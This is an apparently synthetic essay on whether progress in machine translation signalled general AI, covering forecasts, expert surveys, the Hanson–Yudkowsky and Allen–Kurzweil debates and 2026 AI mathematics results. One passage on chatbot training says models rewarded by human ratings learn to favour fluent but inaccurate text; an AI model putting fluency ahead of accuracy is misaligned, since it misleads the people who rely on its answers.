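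If translating well takes everything a person knows, good machine translation and general AI will arrive at about the same time. If counting words is enough, machines may translate well without getting closer to any other ability. If translation is just the first success of a general way of learning from text, other abilities should follow as that kind of learning improves. The record can help decide among these views.

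### Is translation AI-complete?

A problem is AI-complete if a machine could solve it only by having the full range of human intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete problems, such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, by showing how to rewrite each problem as another.

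Nobody has given a proof of that kind for translation, so people argue from examples. Translating Bar-Hillel's toy box example requires knowing how big things are, and translating Wilks's soldiers example requires knowing what bullets do to people. Since a text can be about anything, a translator might need any fact. This is a good argument about a translator who never makes a mistake, but professional translators do make mistakes. If one sentence in 50 depends on such a fact, a program that gets all of those wrong can still get 98 percent of sentences right.

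Speech recognition shows how easily such arguments go wrong. In October 2016 a Microsoft team announced a system that transcribed a standard set of recordings better than people did. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum admitted that in the 1980s he had thought transcribing speech was far harder for a machine than working out the grammar and literal meaning of a written sentence, and had expected that no machine would transcribe speech without being able to analyze sentences in this way. Lumley (2016), in *Brute force and ignorance*, quotes him and points out that the system had no information about nouns or verbs. Pullum had assumed that a machine would need the knowledge people use for the task, as the inventors of the Winograd challenge later assumed about working out what pronouns refer to.

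The idea that translation is a gateway to general AI survived nonetheless. In an article about Google's neural system, the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote that human-quality translation might be "the major inflection point" on the way to something that felt like true AI. The translation researcher Andy Way, trying to calm people down, said that the universal translator would probably be the last *Star Trek* technology to arrive, after teleportation and warp speed. By 2026 machines translated well, and nobody had built a teleporter. However, the translator in the series also works on languages that nobody has met before, which is much harder.

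Popula also gave Google Translate the toy-box story in 2018. The Spanish version put the box in a "corral", which can mean a playpen, while the Italian, French and Chinese versions put it inside a writing pen. A program that had worked out the situation would have chosen the same kind of pen in every language. The Spanish result was probably luck, which shows why one correct translation is weak evidence that general AI is near.

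### Editing time as a countdown

Translated, a translation company in Rome, made the most literal attempt to measure the distance to general AI by translation. Its freelancers correct machine output in an online tool called Matecat, which records how long they take. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* reports that editing time for the 136,000 best performers had fallen along a "surprisingly linear trend". The company's figures were about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and about 2 seconds in 2022. Checking a colleague's translation takes about one second per word, so the forecast is a short calculation:

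(3.5 − 2) / 7 ≈ 0.21 seconds per year

(2 − 1) / 0.21 ≈ 5 years

That gives a date of about 2027. Translated called this moment the singularity, a word that usually means the point when machines become smarter than people. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, told TNW (2023) that it would come within the decade, "at least for the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity".

With those limits, the claim is a sensible forecast about translation that has held up fairly well, but it is no longer a forecast about the singularity. Editing time doesn't measure whether the system can do anything else, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a better editing tool or easier texts. It also falls when the output is so fluent that a tired translator overlooks the mistakes, which is the danger Bar-Hillel warned about. The decline must also slow eventually, because a straight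 line would reach zero editing time by about 2031.

### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was translating most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening within eight years. They expected two harder translation tasks to take longer, with 10 years for a machine to learn a new language from subtitled films and 16.6 years to decipher one from a single Rosetta Stone.

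The surveyed researchers expected mathematics to take much longer, with 43.4 years until a system could routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in a larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and added one about famous unsolved problems.

| Milestone | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
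|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2033 or earlier | Reached for widely used languages |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Largely reached |
| Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | not asked | 2050 | Reached |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2047 | Not reached |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2138 | 2116 | Not reached |

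The translation forecast was about right. By 2024 the best systems were outscoring hired translators at WMT, a higher standard than matching a fluent amateur. The mathematical forecasts were wrong by decades. The full theorem milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, and most of the celebrated results of 2026 answer questions that people had posed, so a strict judge might still say it has not been met.

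The order of events is more informative than the dates. Researchers in 2016 expected about 35 years between good translation and research mathematics, but the actual gap was about two. Machines mastered translation while they still fell short on many other tasks, so it was not AI-complete. Nor was it just a way of manipulating words with no wider use, since closely related systems started proving theorems soon afterwards. The record fits best with the view that translation was an early result of a general way of learning, though the mathematical systems also needed later additions, such as reinforcement learning.

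The experts may have done well on translation partly by chance. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 and found that six milestones had been reached earlier than forecast and six later. When he graded a 2022 repeat of the survey, nine milestones had arrived earlier than its respondents expected and none later. Some had been reached before the survey took place. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the experts in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

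Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, middling or hard problem, whatever year they are asked. For example, he calculates that the expected date for translation slipped from 2023 to 2027 between the two surveys, although translation had clearly improved in the meantime. His calculation summarises the answers differently from the published papers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the same drift for other tasks in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the larger survey. Of the 18 forecasts they could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later.

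Even the wording of a question made a large difference. The 2016 answers for "every task" and "every occupation" were 77 years apart, though the two should mean nearly the same thing. In 2023, respondents asked when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task said 17 years on average, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a smaller survey from 2019 that asked nine people when there would be an even chance of human-level translation. The median answer was 10 years, and the answers ranged from 1 year to 200.

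The 2023 survey also asked researchers what had driven progress in AI, by having them imagine the past decade with only half as much of each input. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Grace and colleagues point out that the differences were modest and that many respondents may have misread the question.

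### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and insight

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated the future of AI on a shared blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself enough to surpass everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to spread across the whole economy. Their forecasts differed because they disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it depended mostly on good algorithms, so a few deep insights could make an enormous difference, while Hanson thought it depended mostly on knowing many things.

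Hanson therefore admired Cyc, a project in which people had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a database, much as Bar-Hillel's impossible encyclopedia would have required. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in such a database with a random string of letters and checking what the program could still do. He said this would show that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. IBM's translation program would pass the test easily, because it relies on counts of words, which stay the same when the words are renamed. The test can expose a program that relies on its readers to supply the meaning of its labels, but passing it doesn't show that a program knows about the world.

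Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but Hanson was right about computing power. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and he cited Norvig's view that massive data beats elegant theories. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson also expected researchers to settle on similar designs and share improvements, and most of them now use the transformer.

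People who reread the debate in 2023 still disagreed about who had won. Some thought Hanson had narrowly won because of the role of computing. Others answered that the transformer is the kind of simple, powerful insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and that researchers in 2008 could have made great progress with it on the machines they had. One reader reversed both verdicts, judging Hanson right about Cyc and Yudkowsky right about the importance of algorithms. This reader regards language models as impressive toys, not a step towards general AI, and therefore thinks their success proves nothing about how to get there.

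That last position is consistent, but if the success of language models doesn't count as evidence, it is hard to see what could settle the debate before general AI exists. Judging by what has happened so far, both men were partly right. Hanson saw that a machine would need an enormous amount of content, but he expected people to write it down. Yudkowsky was right that this would fail, but he underrated how much content and computing a learning program would need. Both missed that the content could come from text people had written for other purposes, which translation researchers were already using by 2008.

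### Allen and Kurzweil on the brain

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had forecast human-level AI for 2029 and a singularity for 2045. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster computers would be of little use without equally advanced software, and that such software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find. They added that the AI programs of the time were brittle and gave nonsense answers outside their narrow fields.

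Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that software was improving too. He cited a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain repeats the same structures many times, so scientists would need to understand far fewer of them than Allen supposed.

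Allen and Kurzweil both expected the decisive knowledge to come from studying the brain. It came from text instead, and the engineers who built language models understood little more about human thought in 2023 than in 2011. Allen may have described the science correctly, but he was wrong that AI had to wait for it. Kurzweil's date looks much less eccentric now than it did then, although his reasons were partly wrong too.

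### Did the translation gains count?

*Performance Trends in AI*, a blog post from January 2017, asked how much neural networks had improved AI. It found sudden jumps in image and speech recognition, but no clear trend in translation. In one contest, the best BLEU score for Arabic fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.40 in 2012, while the best score for Chinese rose from 0.30 to about 0.32. The post noted that people rated Google's new neural translations much more highly than its old ones, but doubted whether neural networks improved BLEU scores at all. It speculated that neural networks are better suited to images and sounds than to symbols, and found no evidence that they were heading for general AI in the near future.

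A reader objected that translation is a language task, and asked which task could demand more understanding of language. The same reader thought that human ratings should count for more than BLEU scores, and that scores understate progress as they approach their maximum. The post had already conceded this last point for images, since no system can be more than 100 percent accurate.

The 2008 and 2012 contests used different texts, so a lower score in 2012 doesn't mean worse translation. A chart in Sennrich's talk *NMT* avoids this problem by using the same English-German test throughout. Phrase-based systems rose from 20.3 to 21.5 in four years, while neural systems went from 18.9 to 24.7 and then 26.0.

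The post's conclusion about general AI was more reasonable. It quoted the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had observed that the field was finding general ways to build narrow systems rather than ways to build general ones. IBM's Candide, for example, was a narrow program built by a general method. A better score on an English-German test could not have shown that this was about to change. The transformer appeared about five months later, and within a few years a single network could translate, answer questions and write programs.

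### Hofstadter changes his mind

In 2018 Douglas Hofstadter thought that admirable machine translation was extremely far away, and four years later he was still unimpressed. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he reported asking GPT-3, an early large language model, when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time. It replied that this happened in October 2016. He called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it didn't know that it didn't know.

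By the summer of 2023 he had reversed himself. He told Amy Jo Kim in a podcast interview that he had always believed machines could match human intelligence in principle, but had thought it too distant to worry about. Then, he said, machines had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, including chess, Go, translation, answering hard questions and writing poetry. He described the collapse of his beliefs as traumatic and said he now thought machines might soon far surpass people.

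He had every reason to resist the conclusion, so his reversal is good evidence that the progress surprised a well-informed critic. It is weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive, because he hadn't made a new measurement, and at about the same time he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was nothing like him. He gave up the belief that a machine needs a lifetime of experience and emotion before it can do such things at all.

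### From translation research to chatbots

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how language models partly descend from statistical translation programs. One of the group was in the audience in 2005 when Franz Och presented Google's first results. His chart showed accuracy rising each time Google doubled the training text, up to well over a trillion words on more than a thousand processors. In a reaction much like the later one to ChatGPT, academics in the room feared for their grants and doctoral students thought their theses were worthless.

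Saphra and colleagues call this the first era of large language models. Google's 2007 n-gram model learned from about as much text as the neural models of the early 2020s. Neural networks entered the field as parts of the older systems. In 2006 Holger Schwenk and colleagues put a neural n-gram model inside a phrase-based translator, but few people followed until 2014. By then, highly parallel graphics chips could train much larger networks. Work on translation later produced attention and the transformer.

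Chatbot developers also inherited the practice of optimizing a system directly for a quality score, as Och did when he tuned translation systems for BLEU. They train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and they too find that the score is an imperfect guide. Raters tend to reward fluent text even when it is inaccurate, so the models learn to put fluency ahead of accuracy.

Later systems did not build on much of the research in statistical translation. For years people tried to improve statistical systems by adding grammar or representations of meaning, and these additions often helped when text was scarce. But Google's statistical system still relied on a phrase table when the company retired it, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that this work produced no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics. Neural translation did not develop from the phrase table either. It replaced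 statistical systems within about two years, after they had improved steadily for a decade.

Later AI systems still use some ideas from translation research, above all attention, and the lesson that more text keeps helping also carried over. Translation research therefore contributed more than video games did, which funded the graphics chips that AI researchers happened to need. Nobody regards a better racing game as a step towards general AI, so contributing to later systems does not by itself make something progress.

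Other fields could have supplied some of this. Statistical language models came to translation from speech recognition, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model in 2003 without translation in mind. So translation may have led to large language models some years sooner without being essential to their development.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s on, thought that researchers habitually mistook an early success for a first step towards their goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits this objection to Bar-Hillel and quotes his own brother Stuart, who compared such claims to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but no tree reaches that far, so it will have to come down and do something completely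 different.

Counting word sequences improved translation but did not lead towards general AI. Each doubling of the text added about the same small gain, and even a program that can count sequences of any length wanders off the subject. In 2007, extrapolating Google's curve to general AI would have been an example of Dreyfus's fallacy. Researchers did have to abandon counting and use neural networks instead.

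The comparison fits the wider research less well. Climbing a tree teaches a monkey nothing about building a rocket, whereas translation researchers kept their data, their tests and the idea of alignment when they changed methods. Dreyfus was also writing about programs that ran on hand-written rules, and he thought people cope with the world through skills that nobody can spell out as rules. Part of that criticism doesn't apply to a network that learns from examples, though one trained on text still has no body and no practical life, which he considered essential.

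It is harder to tell whether language models will get further but still stop short of general AI, because nobody knows a method's limit in advance. The best available check is whether the systems keep doing things that people had expected to be far beyond them. Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, researchers expected research mathematics to take the longest.

### Ten thousand agents and one counterexample

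The 1988 reviewer's "crude force of computers" sounds like a fair description of how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. One agent working nonstop would need about 100 years to put in the same hours. A computer has checked the proof.

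The agents may not have supplied the main idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of the agents' originality, but they still had to turn an approach into a complete proof of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

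The Jacobian conjecture is a cleaner test of the charge of brute force. It concerns maps F that send each point to another point by means of polynomials, which are formulas built from sums and products. The conjecture was that

if det(J_F) is a constant other than zero, then F has an inverse that is also made of polynomials

where J_F is the table of F's rates of change in every direction and "det" is its determinant, a single number calculated from the table at each point. By July 2026 a counterexample that someone had found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample is easy. It is enough to calculate one determinant and then find two different points that F sends to the same place, since no inverse could tell them apart.

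Finding one by trying everything is another matter. Three cubic polynomials in three variables have 60 coefficients between them. If each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be

3^60 ≈ 4 × 10^28

possible maps, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need more than a trillion years. A clever search would skip most of these, but an unrestricted one would also have to try larger coefficients and higher powers. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

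Critics of statistical translation often confused two meanings of "brute force." Tao meant trying candidates one after another. The phrase can also mean using a general method with a great deal of data and computing, and in that sense Fable was produced by brute force as much as Google's language model was. The counterexample shows that brute force in this second sense can produce a system that does much better than trial and error, whereas the reviewer had assumed that crude methods would produce only crude results.

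Some of the year's mathematics does look more like a search. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. According to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026), the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

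### Where opinion stands in 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI in about 2028, and his forecast has barely changed since. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports his latest estimate. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, not one that outdoes everyone at everything. His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Hassabis expects this within two to three years.

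Both men run AI research at Google, so they have an interest in the answer, but people outside the large companies give similar dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group whose median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. The group's forecasts of 2025 test scores were about right, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as roughly junior AI professionals of the kind common in AI safety, so they are not a random sample. Their accuracy on test scores also lends only modest support to their forecast about general AI, because the tests cover tasks that someone has already worked out how to score.

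Some of the sceptics helped build the field. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that large language models are an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, because text leaves most of it out. Richard Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that imitate human writing. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and some might answer differently now.

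The models that the two camps are arguing about have changed. Leading models still begin by learning to predict text, but many also learn from images, and they practise on problems where a program can check the answer. This practice is a form of the learning from experience that Sutton wants, though within a narrow range of tasks. If such a model reaches general AI, supporters could fairly point out that it started from text, though LeCun could also fairly say that text alone did not get it there.

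Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system that passed would have gone from observations to a new law, which Chomsky says statistical models don't do. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits could predict where a planet would go but could not recover Newton's law.
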